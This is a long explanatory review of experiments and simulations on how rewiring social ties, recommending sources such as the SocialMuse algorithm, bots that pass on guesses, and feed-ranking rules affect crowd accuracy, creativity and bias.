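The groups in the experiment were not matched. The researchers had wanted to reassign participants in every round to four networks with identical ties, each under a different treatment. That required 64 people on one server at once, and the software slowed down and crashed. So each group stayed in one condition, with its own members, ties and first forecasts, and differences between groups could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one.

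Another possible explanation is that the participants knew too little. Rewiring can only redistribute knowledge that someone in the group already has. Judging from their written reasons, most participants seemed to take the task seriously, but few seemed to have evidence that the others lacked. This would explain why every rule did poorly, but not why the polarize rule did better than the others.

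The explanation they pursue furthest is that the participants' first estimates were distributed differently from the simulated agents'. Most of the simulated agents' estimates were close to the truth, with a tail of estimates further away. The participants' forecasts had little skew in either direction.

The experiment also had no group whose ties were changed at random, a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Burton and colleagues simulated such a condition but rejected it as a baseline because ties in real networks don't change at random between conversations. Without it, even a clear advantage for polarize would not show whether people benefited from seeing those particular estimates or just from seeing new ones.

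### How the first guesses affect which network works best

Almaatouq and colleagues had already studied how the shape of the first guesses changes the effect of a network. Guesses of positive quantities, such as populations or prices, tend to have a long right tail, which means that most are low and a few are enormous. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence, measured by ω (omega), and the others share the rest equally:

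group's estimate = ω × that person's guess + (1 − ω) × mean of all guesses

When ω is 0 the network is completely decentralized, and when it is 1 a single person decides. Almaatouq and colleagues calculated that when the distribution of guesses is heavy-tailed, the centralized estimate is often closer to the truth than the plain mean.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 80 and a tenth guesses 1,080. The plain mean is 180. If one of the nine becomes the influential person and ω is 1/3, the group's estimate drops to about 147. A random choice of influential person has this result nine times out of ten, because few people have extreme views.

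But the tenth choice raises the estimate to 480. Averaged over all ten choices, the squared error is 16,400, compared with 6,400 for the plain mean. In general, when the influential person is chosen at random, the model's average squared error equals the collective error of the plain mean plus ω² times the diversity of the guesses. Centralization can therefore bring a group closer to the truth most of the time and still increase its average squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the best structure can change with the measure of error, so a platform's operators would have to decide whether being closer most of the time matters more than avoiding very large errors.

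They then reanalysed four earlier experiments, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and Becker and colleagues, with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they checked whether a bell curve or a curve with a long right tail (a lognormal distribution) better fit the first guesses. The long-tailed curve fit better for most tasks. On those tasks, groups were more likely to improve after exchanging guesses. Centralized influence, as the researchers defined it, went with lower error on those tasks but higher error on tasks where the bell curve fit better.

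In that last comparison, however, they counted groups without any exchange as decentralized and nearly every kind of exchange as centralized, reasoning that some people always end up more influential than others. The data are therefore more direct evidence of when communication helps than of which network is best.

### Matching the rule to the task

Burton and colleagues used the same 54 tasks to test whether the distribution of first guesses also determines which rewiring rule works best. They drew simulated agents' first guesses from real ones, such as 278 people's estimates of London's population, and rescaled each task's guesses to run from 0 to 1. They then ran each task 500 times with matched networks. Skewness measures how lopsided the guesses are, and is zero when they are symmetrical.

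| Network | Tasks on which it had the lowest error | Average skewness of those tasks | Average collective error on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-extreme | 31 | 9.47 | 0.017 |
| Scheduling | 8 | 3.21 | 0.016 |
| Polarize | 15 | 1.56 | 0.016 |
| Static | 0 | – | 0.016 |

Mean-extreme did best when the guesses were highly skewed, probably because it corrects the highest ones. On such tasks, a few enormous guesses squeeze the others towards the bottom of the 0-to-1 scale, so the mean is below 0.5. The algorithm then shows the lowest guess to the three people with the highest guesses, who lower theirs, and this reduces the inflated mean. Polarize instead leaves the highest guess uncorrected and shows it to two people in the middle. When the guesses are closer to symmetrical, polarize keeps errors on both sides, which can cancel out, while mean-extreme pulls in only one side. Each algorithm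 increased collective error on the tasks that suited the other.

A platform that applied any one rule to every task would gain almost nothing, since the rules' average errors are almost identical. Mean-extreme performed best on the most tasks but had the highest average error, so its larger errors on the other tasks must have outweighed that advantage. A platform might benefit from choosing the right rule for each task. Burton and colleagues argue that an algorithm could do this using the skewness of the first estimates, before anyone communicates and without knowing the correct answer.

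Skewness shows which side of the estimates has the longer tail, but not whether the truth lies on that side. When people estimate a city's population, the enormous guesses are usually mistakes, and experience with similar questions can confirm this. When they forecast an event, the few who disagree with everyone else may be the best informed. Choosing mean-extreme because the forecasts were skewed would then reduce the influence of those members. Skewness is therefore most useful for familiar kinds of question whose answers eventually become known, and less useful for the unique events for which Burton and colleagues hoped to avoid needing the truth.

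### Evidence since the experiment

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication with people, or an experiment in which an algorithm picks a rule to suit the first estimates. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that Burton has since worked on ranking posts with the same aim. Several other studies test parts of the reasoning behind the rules.

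The best support for polarize comes from experiments without a network. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* describes four experiments with 1,362 adults, in which the researchers gave half the crowd a very low starting value and the other half a very high one before asking for estimates. This reduced collective error in both estimation and forecasting, because the two halves erred in opposite directions. *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas, 2023) had presented the same trade-off a year earlier. But the researchers chose the two starting values, whereas polarize uses whatever extremes the group contains, and these may both be on the same side of the truth.

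Other work points to a risk in showing one person's estimate to several others, as mean-extreme and polarize both do. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Participants saw the other members' previous estimates and a thermometer that was accurate but, as far as they knew, might be unreliable. In some groups, the researchers added a small random error to each estimate separately for each viewer. In others, they added the error before displaying the estimate, so several people could see the same wrong number. Groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value (p = 0.016). Their members followed one another no more closely than people in the other groups, but that influence did more damage because it pushed everyone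 in the same direction.

Communication can also correct a shared bias without an algorithm. *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias*, a preregistered study of 1,600 people, reports that sharing information in this way corrected the tendency to stick too close to an arbitrary starting number. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six experiments with 2,236 trials and found that estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. In decentralized networks and open discussions, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose mean became less accurate. Since ordinary conversation already improves individual estimates, improving them is not enough to show that a rewiring algorithm is useful.

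In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants chose whom to follow, and a chatbot was one of the options. Over three rounds, most followed it at least once, and people in networks with the bot moved closer to the truth than those in the control condition. The bot added a new source of information, which none of Burton and colleagues' rewiring rules does. If Burton's participants did badly because nobody knew much, adding a well-informed source might help more than rearranging their connections.

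Experiments with AI agents can change a group's network while holding other conditions fixed, which proved impossible with people. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) kept the agents, their first answers, the tasks and the amount of communication the same and varied only the network. Accuracy improved in all five networks, including a ring, a star and a fully connected group, but the speed and size of the improvement differed. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) tested rewiring. Language models arranged in a ring could settle into separate clusters that agreed internally but not with each other. When the researchers changed which peers each model saw, but not how many, the whole panel came to agree. The study measured only agreement, so the panels may have agreed on worse answers.

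An algorithm might also leave the ties alone and change how much members respond to one another. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) calculates how open to influence each member should be for the group's average to end up as close as possible to the truth. The method suits networks of sensors, where an engineer can set that openness directly. It also requires knowing how far each member's first estimate tends to be from the truth, information that Burton and colleagues' rules were meant to work without.

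## Can recommending whom to learn from make a group more inventive?

When a group lists ideas, a second suggestion to use a shoe as a hammer adds nothing, whereas every estimate counts toward a group's average even if two people give the same one. An algorithm that recommends sources of inspiration therefore has to lead people to ideas that prompt new ones, without leading everyone to the same ones. *Creativity in temporal social networks* (Baten, Bagley and colleagues, 2019) began a series of experiments on this problem with a study of 288 people.

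### Following the same creative people

In each of six trials, six people (the sources) first listed unusual uses for five everyday objects. Then 36 followers each had two of these sources. In each of five rounds, followers spent three minutes listing uses for an object, then saw their sources' ideas for it and had three more minutes to add to their lists. They could not resubmit a source's idea, and those with the most rare ideas earned a bonus. After each round, half the followers saw and rated the ideas of all six sources and could then change which two they followed. The other half kept their original two. Another 36 people worked alone.

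Followers who could choose whom to follow moved towards the most creative sources. A source's average novelty rating and number of rare ideas together explained about 72% of the variation in popularity. Popular sources' ideas also overlapped less with their followers' earlier ideas, and followers with no popular source scored lowest on all three measures of creativity. The usual explanation is that people begin with closely related memories, and an idea they had not considered gives them a new place to start.

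But by the fifth round, people who had chosen the same two sources were producing more similar ideas than people who shared one source or none, although they never saw one another's work. Sharing sources may not have caused this, because in the fixed networks, the ideas of people who shared both sources were no more similar than those of people who shared neither. People who think alike may choose the same sources, or sharing may matter only when the sources are the most creative ones.

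Followers who chose their sources and those who could not both had more rare ideas than people who worked alone, but overall the two groups did not differ significantly. In the scatter-plot experiments of Almaatouq and colleagues, by contrast, choosing whom to follow cut errors sharply. Copying makes a rare idea less rare, but it does not make a good estimate less accurate. In simulations by Baten and colleagues, sending everyone to the top performers produced the most rare ideas if each person reacted to them differently, and none if everyone reacted in the same way.

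Outside the laboratory, people don't always seek out the most original work. *Generation and influence of eccentric ideas on social networks* reports that ideas further from the local average drew more likes in writing experiments and on the social network Gab. But *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports that users of Artbreeder, where people remix one another's images, preferred to build on simpler and less novel ones. Across the 130,882 lineages of images studied, the more novel images nonetheless led to more popular remixes. A recommender on such a site might need to send people towards the most creative members rather than away from them.

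### How far to spread attention

The researchers suggested that social media companies recommend a more varied set of people to follow, according to the University of Rochester, where most of the team worked. In *Novel idea generation in social networks*, Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2022) then tested how widely followers should spread their attention. The experiment had 312 participants in four trials, each with six sources and 72 followers. All the followers in a trial saw the same ideas and chose their own sources. Only the follower counts displayed beside the sources differed.

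One group saw no counts, and the researchers used its choices to rank the sources into a top, a middle and a bottom pair. A second group saw the true counts. A third saw the counts of the top and middle pairs swapped, and the last saw the whole ranking reversed, so that the bottom pair looked the most popular.

People tended to follow sources with inflated counts and rated those sources' ideas as slightly more novel. The groups that saw the partial swap did best, producing the most rare ideas per person and the most distinct ideas in total. The groups that saw the reversed ranking produced the fewest rare ideas and the least variety. Their ideas also repeated one another the most, even though their attention was the most evenly spread. Weak sources probably prompt obvious ideas that many people would have had anyway, so spreading attention reduces redundancy only if the additional sources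 are good.

The researchers tested only one intermediate arrangement, so their result suggests that a middle ground exists but doesn't show where it is. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where the fixed networks gave every source exactly six followers and did no worse than the networks people chose. A platform that copied the method would have to display false follower counts, whereas recommendations can spread attention without deceiving anyone.

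### How SocialMuse chooses a recommendation

In *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (2024), Baten, Bangash and colleagues built an algorithm called SocialMuse to find the balance from data. Before each new round, it recommends two of the six sources to each follower.

The algorithm predicts how many ideas a person will add to the group's pool after seeing the sources' ideas. If someone then lists five new uses for a shoe, but earlier followers have already listed three of them, the score is two. The researchers trained it on 360 followers from three earlier experiments, including the two experiments described above.

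SocialMuse predicts the score from two main kinds of information. Semantic features describe the ideas from the previous round, including how varied the person's own ideas were, how varied the sources' were, and how far apart they all were in meaning. Network features describe who has followed whom, including how many people have already taken part, how unevenly they chose among the six sources, and how much this person's sources would overlap with everyone else's.

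The predictor is an XGBoost model, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It explained 32.58% of the variation in scores (its R-squared) among people left out of its training data, and its predictions were off by 1.44 ideas on average. Ridge regression, a much simpler linear method, explained 30.84%, so the choice of model mattered little. Network features alone explained 26.31% and semantic features alone 10.80%.

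For each of the 15 possible pairs of the six sources, SocialMuse models the network that would result if the person followed that pair, then predicts how many new ideas the person would contribute. It recommends the pair with the highest prediction, but the person can ignore the advice. The recommendation comes with one of two reasons, better inspiration or less redundancy, depending on which kind of feature most distinguished that pair from the others.

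The R-squared is a poor measure of how well the algorithm compares pairs. Two of the algorithm's strongest predictors are the variety of the person's own ideas and the number of people who have already taken part. Both are the same for all 15 pairs, so they improve the prediction without helping to choose between the pairs. A recommender could have a high R-squared because it identifies creative people, and still be bad at choosing whom they should follow.

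### What happened when people received the recommendations

Baten and colleagues tested SocialMuse in ten trials with 420 people. Each trial had six sources, 18 followers who received recommendations and 18 who did not. Both groups of followers saw the same sources and listed uses for everyday objects over the same five rounds. The table shows the results per round for the ideas followers listed after seeing their sources' ideas.

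| Measure | Without recommendations | Change with SocialMuse | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added to the pool, per person | 2.49 | +0.46 | 18% higher |
| Ideas nobody else in the group had, per person | 1.70 | +0.40 | 24% higher |
| Distinct ideas, per network | 55.23 | +8.70 | 16% higher |
| Semantic variety of a person's ideas | 6.52 | +0.70 | 11% higher |
| Novelty of a person's best idea | 1.05 | +0.012 | 1% higher |
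| Concentration of followers (Gini coefficient) | 0.32 | −0.07 | 22% lower |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The Creativity Quotient measures semantic variety by counting the concepts in a person's ideas and subtracting their overlap in meaning, so ten uses that are all kinds of container score lower than ten unrelated uses. Software estimated how novel human judges would find each idea. The small size of the gain in novelty matters to a group that wants one excellent idea rather than a long list.

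The Gini coefficient is 0 when every source has the same number of followers, and it rises as a few sources attract more of them. With 18 people following two sources each, follower counts of 12, 8, 7, 4, 4 and 1 give a coefficient of 0.32, while counts of 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2 give 0.25. The average difference between the conditions was about what would result from moving two of the 36 ties from the most popular source to less popular ones. Some sources still had many more followers than others with SocialMuse, much as they did after the partial swap in the earlier experiment.

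Followers became less concentrated than in the control group only after more than ten people had taken part. By then the pool held many ideas and repetition was more likely. With each additional participant, the next person contributed about 0.13 fewer new ideas. In these larger networks, SocialMuse also based its choices more on network features and less on the meaning of the ideas.

### Why helping one person at a time helped the group

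SocialMuse makes recommendations for one person and one round at a time, without calculating what is best for the whole network. The network still produced more distinct ideas because of the target SocialMuse uses to choose each recommendation.

Suppose Ana lists five new ideas. Ben then lists five, but two repeat Ana's, so he adds three. Cara lists five, but four repeat earlier ideas, so she adds one. Their scores of 5, 3 and 1 sum to 9, the number of distinct ideas in the pool. Because each score counts only the ideas that person added, raising one score without lowering another raises the group's total by the same amount. In the experiment, 0.46 more new ideas from each of 18 people comes to 8.3, close to the 8.70 that Baten and colleagues measured for whole networks.

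If the target rated each person's ideas separately, the algorithm could send everyone to the two best sources and count the same brilliant idea 18 times. Rewarding individual accuracy has a similar flaw in estimation tasks, because every member can improve while the group's average gets worse. An algorithm could instead reward people for improving the average, but it would need the true answer, whereas detecting a repeated idea requires only a list of the ideas so far.

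Individual and group gains still don't match perfectly. SocialMuse takes account of earlier contributors but not later ones, so an idea that was new when Ben submitted it may lose its value if five others repeat it. This does not seem to have cancelled the benefit, because people with recommendations also had more ideas that nobody else in the final group shared. The target also doesn't measure quality. Once the researchers had discarded inappropriate answers, a dull new idea counted as much as an excellent one.

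### What else could explain the gain

The control group received no recommendations, so the experiment shows that the recommendations as a whole helped, but it can't separate the model's skill from the effect of any suggestion that spreads attention. A comparison with random pairs, or with a simple rule such as recommending the least-followed of the four best sources, would have tested this. The partial swap of follower counts also increased the number of distinct ideas, and it used no predictive model.

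The explanations may also have made people try harder, because telling them that a pair would reduce redundancy reminded them that the bonus depended on having ideas others did not. People who tried harder may have written longer lists, which tend to raise every creativity score in the table because they contain more new ideas and concepts and more chances of one outstanding idea. Extra effort would not explain why followers were less concentrated, so the recommendations did change whom people followed, but it is unclear how much of the creative gain came from that change.

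The people whose creativity the researchers scored never interacted. Followers did not see one another's ideas, and the sources had finished before the followers began. Baten and colleagues point out that some real settings are similar, such as when a designer who browses a portfolio site competes with people whose work they have never seen. But on most platforms, followers are also sources for others. If a recommendation changes what Ana produces, it also changes what her followers see. The experiment could not measure whether such effects add or remove variety over time.

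The setting was easier than a platform in other ways. The model had learned from people working on the same five objects, so its performance on other tasks is unknown. It could also check every pair of sources, because there were only 15. A thousand sources would give 499,500 pairs. A platform with millions of users would have to narrow the candidates first with a cruder rule, which might discard the most useful ones.

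Recommendations also affected how people judged ideas. Followers rated the ideas of all six sources on a five-point scale, and the average rating was about 3.2. The same idea from the same source received a slightly higher rating, by 0.042 points on average, when SocialMuse had recommended that source to the person rating it. A platform that used such ratings to train its next recommender would partly be training it on the effects of its own earlier recommendations. It could avoid this by using ratings from people who had not seen any recommendations.

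### Bots that pass on other people's guesses

An algorithm can also recommend ideas rather than people. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) tested bots that passed guesses between distant parts of a network.

The 1,875 participants, in 125 groups of 15, searched for a secret word among 20,000 nouns. The secret word was worth 20,000 points, and other words generally earned more the closer they were to it in meaning. In each of 25 rounds, participants entered a word, learned its score and saw their neighbours' latest words and scores.

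Each group played one game with its members playing separately, one as an ordinary network and three with a pair of bots in the network. Each bot chose one of its neighbours' latest words and sent it to the other bot, which showed it to its own neighbours. If the neighbours' words were "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk", the most-similar bot chose "cat", the word closest in meaning to the others on average. The least-similar bot chose "desk", and the random bot chose any of the four. None of the bots used the scores or the secret word.

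The researchers made some games harder by adding a decoy, a second word around which other words earned extra points. A narrow decoy affected relatively few words, while a wide one raised the scores of 12,000 words, so a word's meaning became a poor guide to its score. Decoys could also be tall or short, depending on how many points they were worth.

Working in a network improved the average guess compared with working alone, but adding bots made no significant difference overall. The most-similar bot's performance relative to a network without bots was better in easier games, those with no decoy or a tall, narrow one, than in games with a short, wide decoy. The evidence for short, narrow decoys was weaker. This difference between games is weaker evidence for the bot than a general advantage over groups without bots would be. The bots also didn't significantly improve the best guess in a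 game, which is often what matters in a search for an invention.

A word that resembles several other guesses marks an area where people are converging. On the easier problems, that area tended to be close to the secret word, so the most-similar bot passed on useful guesses. With a wide decoy, people could not tell which area was worth exploring, and spreading their most typical guess did not help. The bots also added ties to the network, which may explain some of the benefit but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the least-similar and random bots added ties too and showed no such pattern.

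The most-similar bot spread typical ideas, whereas SocialMuse rewarded unusual ones, because their tasks called for different approaches. A word search has one target, so a group makes progress by converging on the right area, while a list of uses for a shoe grows only if people think of different ones. A platform would need to know which kind of problem its users were working on to choose between the two approaches.

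Records of solo work may also be a poor way for recommendation algorithms to identify who will do well in a group. In the word search, a person's solo performance correlated only weakly with their performance in a network (0.18 to 0.23), whereas their performances in two networked games correlated at 0.38 to 0.54.

### Newer tests, including language models

Shortly after SocialMuse, researchers began using language models to choose which colleagues' ideas people see. Shin, Khatri and colleagues built two chatbots for groups whose members work at different times (*Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots*, 2025). After a user enters an idea, the chatbot shows three ideas from other members, either similar or dissimilar to it, and suggests adding a new idea or improving one. A small language model judged similarity as accurately as GPT-4 and faster.

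A study with 48 people compared two chatbots. One guided people through a fixed process, first diversifying their ideas and then improving them. The other used an algorithm that tries different options and increasingly selects those that have worked for the user. Both helped participants build on others' ideas. The fixed process helped more with diversifying, while the adaptive one left people about as satisfied as a session with a human facilitator. Both chatbots showed people their peers' ideas, so the comparison can't establish whether recommending ideas was better than letting people browse. The chatbots' instructions also differed, so it is hard to isolate the effect of which ideas they showed.

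Tools of this kind are rare. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) found that most systems support one person at a time and few support groups. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) describes one exception, Conversational Swarm Intelligence, which divides a large group into small discussions and places a language-model agent in each. The agent picks out important points and passes them to an agent in another discussion chosen by a matchmaking system. This is a more elaborate version of Ueshima and colleagues' relay, but the paper reports no results for idea generation.

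*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar word search to test whether it matters who supplies the guess that people see. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In the group conditions, different players took the rounds in turn, and each saw the best guess from the previous round. Some games had only people, some had only copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some mixed the two.

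Mixed groups had the highest average score, although the human groups caught up by the last two rounds. The language models did much better after seeing human guesses than after seeing guesses from copies of themselves, while people scored about the same in mixed groups as in human groups. When left to themselves, the models stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, while people explored more widely. A mixture of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat either model alone, but not the groups that included people. The results suggest that a recommender can help by showing people, or models, the work of someone who searches differently. The researchers assigned players to rounds at random, so the study did not test a method for finding such a person.

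As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment comparing SocialMuse with random recommendations or with a simple rule for spreading attention. Simulations could help researchers decide which rules to test on people. *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026) proposes a framework for this purpose that connects how individuals generate ideas with what a population produces.

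## Does changing which posts people see help a crowd judge better?

Platforms that rank feeds already choose which members' judgments or posts others see, so they could adopt a better rule for choosing more easily than they could change who is connected to whom. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested one such rule in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, using a task simple enough to measure accuracy and bias separately.

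### Paying people to hope for green

Participants looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged whether more were blue or green. The split was always 48 to 52 or 49 to 51. A correct answer earned five cents. Some participants also earned a tenth of a cent for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. Someone with a bonus for green dots had a reason to hope for green, but no reason to answer "green" after seeing more blue dots. People tend to perceive what they hope for, which psychologists call motivated perception.

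The researchers recruited people in waves of eight, and each wave in a group consisted of new people. The first wave judged alone. In the social groups, each later wave saw how the previous wave had judged the same mix of dots, for example that six of eight people had chosen green.

The first experiment had 2,400 participants. Half of each group was assigned green and half blue, but the researchers translated the answers so that someone with a bonus for blue seemed to be following others with the same bonus. People without a bonus also had an assigned colour, but they did not know about it and the researchers used it only for comparison.

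| Condition | Correct judgments | Judgments for the assigned colour |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no colour bonus | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Social, no colour bonus | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Alone, colour bonus | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Social, colour bonus | 64.6% | 61.8% |

Each colour was in the majority half the time, so an unbiased person would choose the assigned colour on 50% of judgments. Among people with a bonus, seeing others' judgments increased both accuracy and bias. The figures imply that accuracy rose from about 67% to 76% when the assigned colour, which these people hoped to see, was correct, and fell from about 55% to 53% when it was wrong.

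Hardy and colleagues explain this with a model of how someone combines three influences:

log-odds of choosing green = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

Here k of the n people in the previous wave chose green, and α is the weight the viewer gives to their answers. The evidence in the display is γ and the viewer's own bias is β, both positive when they favour green. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance.

Suppose the display gives no clue either way (γ = 0), everyone has a bias of 0.3 towards green, and α is 0.23, close to the value the researchers estimated. The first wave, judging alone, chooses green 57% of the time. If the second wave sees that average split, it chooses green 61% of the time. The third reaches 62%, and later waves level off at about 63%. The share rises because each later wave adds its own bias to the bias in the answers it sees, even though each person's own bias stays at 0.3.

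Evidence and bias enter the formula in the same way, so passing judgments along amplifies both. The model assumes that people accept others' answers without correcting for bias. Someone who knew that the previous wave had earned money for green dots could discount its answers, and people on social media may sometimes do this when they know a contact's politics.

### Resampling the judgments people see

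If bias grows because each wave sees a biased sample of judgments, an algorithm could show it a fairer sample. Hardy and colleagues used a statistical method called importance sampling, which gives each judgment a weight:

weight = p(judgment) / q(judgment)

The denominator, q, is the probability that this person would give that answer, allowing for their bias. The numerator, p, is the probability of the same answer under the target distribution, which in these experiments described someone with no bias. The algorithm draws eight judgments from the original eight, with repeats allowed, and picks each with probability proportional to its weight. Each member of the next wave gets a separate draw.

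For example, suppose eight people with a bonus for green judge an ambiguous display. An unbiased person would choose green half the time, but each of these people chooses it 60% of the time. Six choose green and two choose blue. Each green judgment gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each blue one gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The green weights add up to 5 and the blue to 2.5, so two thirds of the draws are green. The next wave sees about 5.3 green judgments on average instead of six.

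The weights also depend on who made the judgment, with an answer that goes against a person's own bias counting for more. For example, if one of the people who chose blue had only a 20% chance of doing so because of their bias, that judgment would have a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

The algorithm estimates each person's bias from all of that person's judgments, and the evidence in each display from everyone's judgments of it, so it does not require the correct answers. When a display actually contains more green dots, even an unbiased person is likely to choose green, so p rises and the algorithm preserves most of the evidence.

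Resampling does need a target bias. The researchers could set it to zero because equal numbers of people had bonuses for green and blue. Elsewhere, they suggest using the population's average bias. That would correct a group that leans further one way than the population does, but it would pass on any misconception the whole population shares. Mean-extreme rewiring had a similar weakness when simulated forecasters shared a bias. Resampling also can't add a view that nobody in the group chose, so if all eight people choose green, every draw will be green.

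Two more experiments tested the method. In the first, with 2,464 people, everyone in a group had a bonus for the same colour, which made the group an echo chamber. In the second, with 960 people and only two waves, the ordinary feed was more likely to pass on judgments from strongly biased people, as can happen online when people with extreme views post more often.

| Experiment and condition | Judgments for the bonus colour | Correct judgments |
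|---|---|---|
| Echo chambers: alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Echo chambers: ordinary feed | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Echo chambers: resampled feed | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Biased people heard more: alone | 52.7% | – |
| Biased people heard more: ordinary feed | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Biased people heard more: resampled feed | 54.0% | 59.9% |

Resampling removed most of the bias that the ordinary feed had added, 2.2 of 2.7 percentage points in the echo chambers and 3.6 of 4.9 in the other experiment. Both reductions were statistically significant (p = 0.006 and p = 0.005), but the small differences in accuracy between the two feeds were not. In the echo chambers, the algorithm passed on judgments from all participants at similar rates, so it did not reduce bias by filtering out the most biased people. Resampling also reduced bias and made judgments slightly more accurate in simulations of networks with up to 256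 people, including networks dominated by a few well-connected members.

These percentages are averages over individual judgments, and a majority vote can be right much more often than the individual voters. If eight people each have a 60.8% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 73% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. In the first experiment, individuals who had seen others' judgments were right 64.6% of the time. A platform that wants only the crowd's answer might therefore be better off collecting votes before anyone sees a feed. Resampling is more useful when people will act on their own judgments.

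### Five feeds built from the same votes

Social media users usually see arguments rather than a tally of answers, and people disagree about how to interpret them. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared five feeds that chose among the same arguments. A later version of the study, published at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2026, had the same main findings.

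In the first stage, about 500 people in the United States voted on 72 short posts, which the researchers had paraphrased from real ones. Each of six topics had 12 posts, half arguing for a claim and half against it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass. They upvoted 57% of posts that supported their existing belief and 24% of those that opposed it, and were more likely to vote on toxic posts than to pass.

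In the second stage, about 1,000 new participants each saw three of the 12 posts on every topic. The researchers assigned each person to one of five feeds, which used the first group's votes as follows.

| Feed | The three posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three, drawn separately for each person |
| Engagement-based | Those with the most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalized engagement-based | Those with the most upvotes from the viewer's own political side |
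| Bridging-based | Those with the most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the highest sum of upvotes from the other side and passes from the viewer's own side |

Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives vote on a post. Among the liberals, 20 upvote it, 50 pass and 30 downvote it. Among the conservatives, 70 upvote it, 20 pass and 10 downvote it. Its engagement score is 130, the sum of its upvotes and downvotes. Its personalized score is 20 for a liberal viewer and 70 for a conservative one. The bridging feed would probably leave it out, because it has 3.5 conservative upvotes for every liberal one. Its intelligence-based score is 120 for a liberal viewer (70 conservative upvotes and 50 liberal passes) and 40 for a conservative one (20 liberal upvotes and 20 conservative passes).

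The personalized engagement feed was the most similar to those on commercial platforms. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking and found that it amplified emotional content hostile to opposing groups.

Bridging-based ranking is meant to promote posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, uses a version of it. The rule in this experiment rewarded balance but not popularity, so a post with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 90 from one side and 80 from the other.

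Intelligence-based ranking is meant to promote posts that will change people's beliefs in ways that make the group more accurate. Burton proposed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence*. The experiment's rule worked without information about which posts were true. It was based on a guess that an argument one side values and the other neglects may contain facts the second side has missed.

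### Which feed made people more accurate

Participants rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, voted on the three posts, and then rated their belief again. Three topics were matters of opinion: whether platforms should never ban or remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity. Burton and colleagues measured consensus on these topics by how much the variance of beliefs fell.

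The other three topics were forecasts for the end of July 2023: whether the S&P 500 share index would be lower than six months earlier (it was not), whether that July would be the hottest on record (it was) and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% (it was not). The researchers coded each event as 100 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then measured the change in collective error and in average individual error.

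Participants never interacted, so the researchers assembled groups statistically. From the roughly 200 people who saw each feed, they drew 10,000 different samples of 100. They calculated how often a randomly chosen group from one feed did better than one from another, and averaged that probability across the three relevant topics. A value of 50% means neither feed did better. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything above 51% as support for a feed.

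| Compared with | Bridging-based feed: greater gain in consensus | Intelligence-based feed: greater drop in collective error | Intelligence-based feed: greater drop in individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement-based | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement-based | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Both alternatives did better than personalized engagement, but the bridging-based feed, which was designed to produce consensus, usually produced less of it than the other three, including the intelligence-based feed. The intelligence-based feed may have moved people towards the middle by showing them the other side's arguments, while posts with balanced approval gave neither side much reason to change its mind.

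The intelligence-based feed beat three others on accuracy but did clearly worse than the non-personalized engagement-based feed. Burton says in the University of Copenhagen's account that the intelligence algorithm beat engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 results it beat only the personalized version of that ranking.

Participants' opinions of the feeds were a poor guide to accuracy. They rated posts in the engagement-based feed as less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed. They gave the personalized engagement feed the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes, and found its posts the most insightful. Yet Burton and colleagues conclude that this feed left people more polarized and less accurate than any other. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the intelligence-based feed beat random posts by a wider margin than it beat personalized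 engagement.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that a more varied feed on Bluesky reduced exposure to toxic posts while users still enjoyed the platform.

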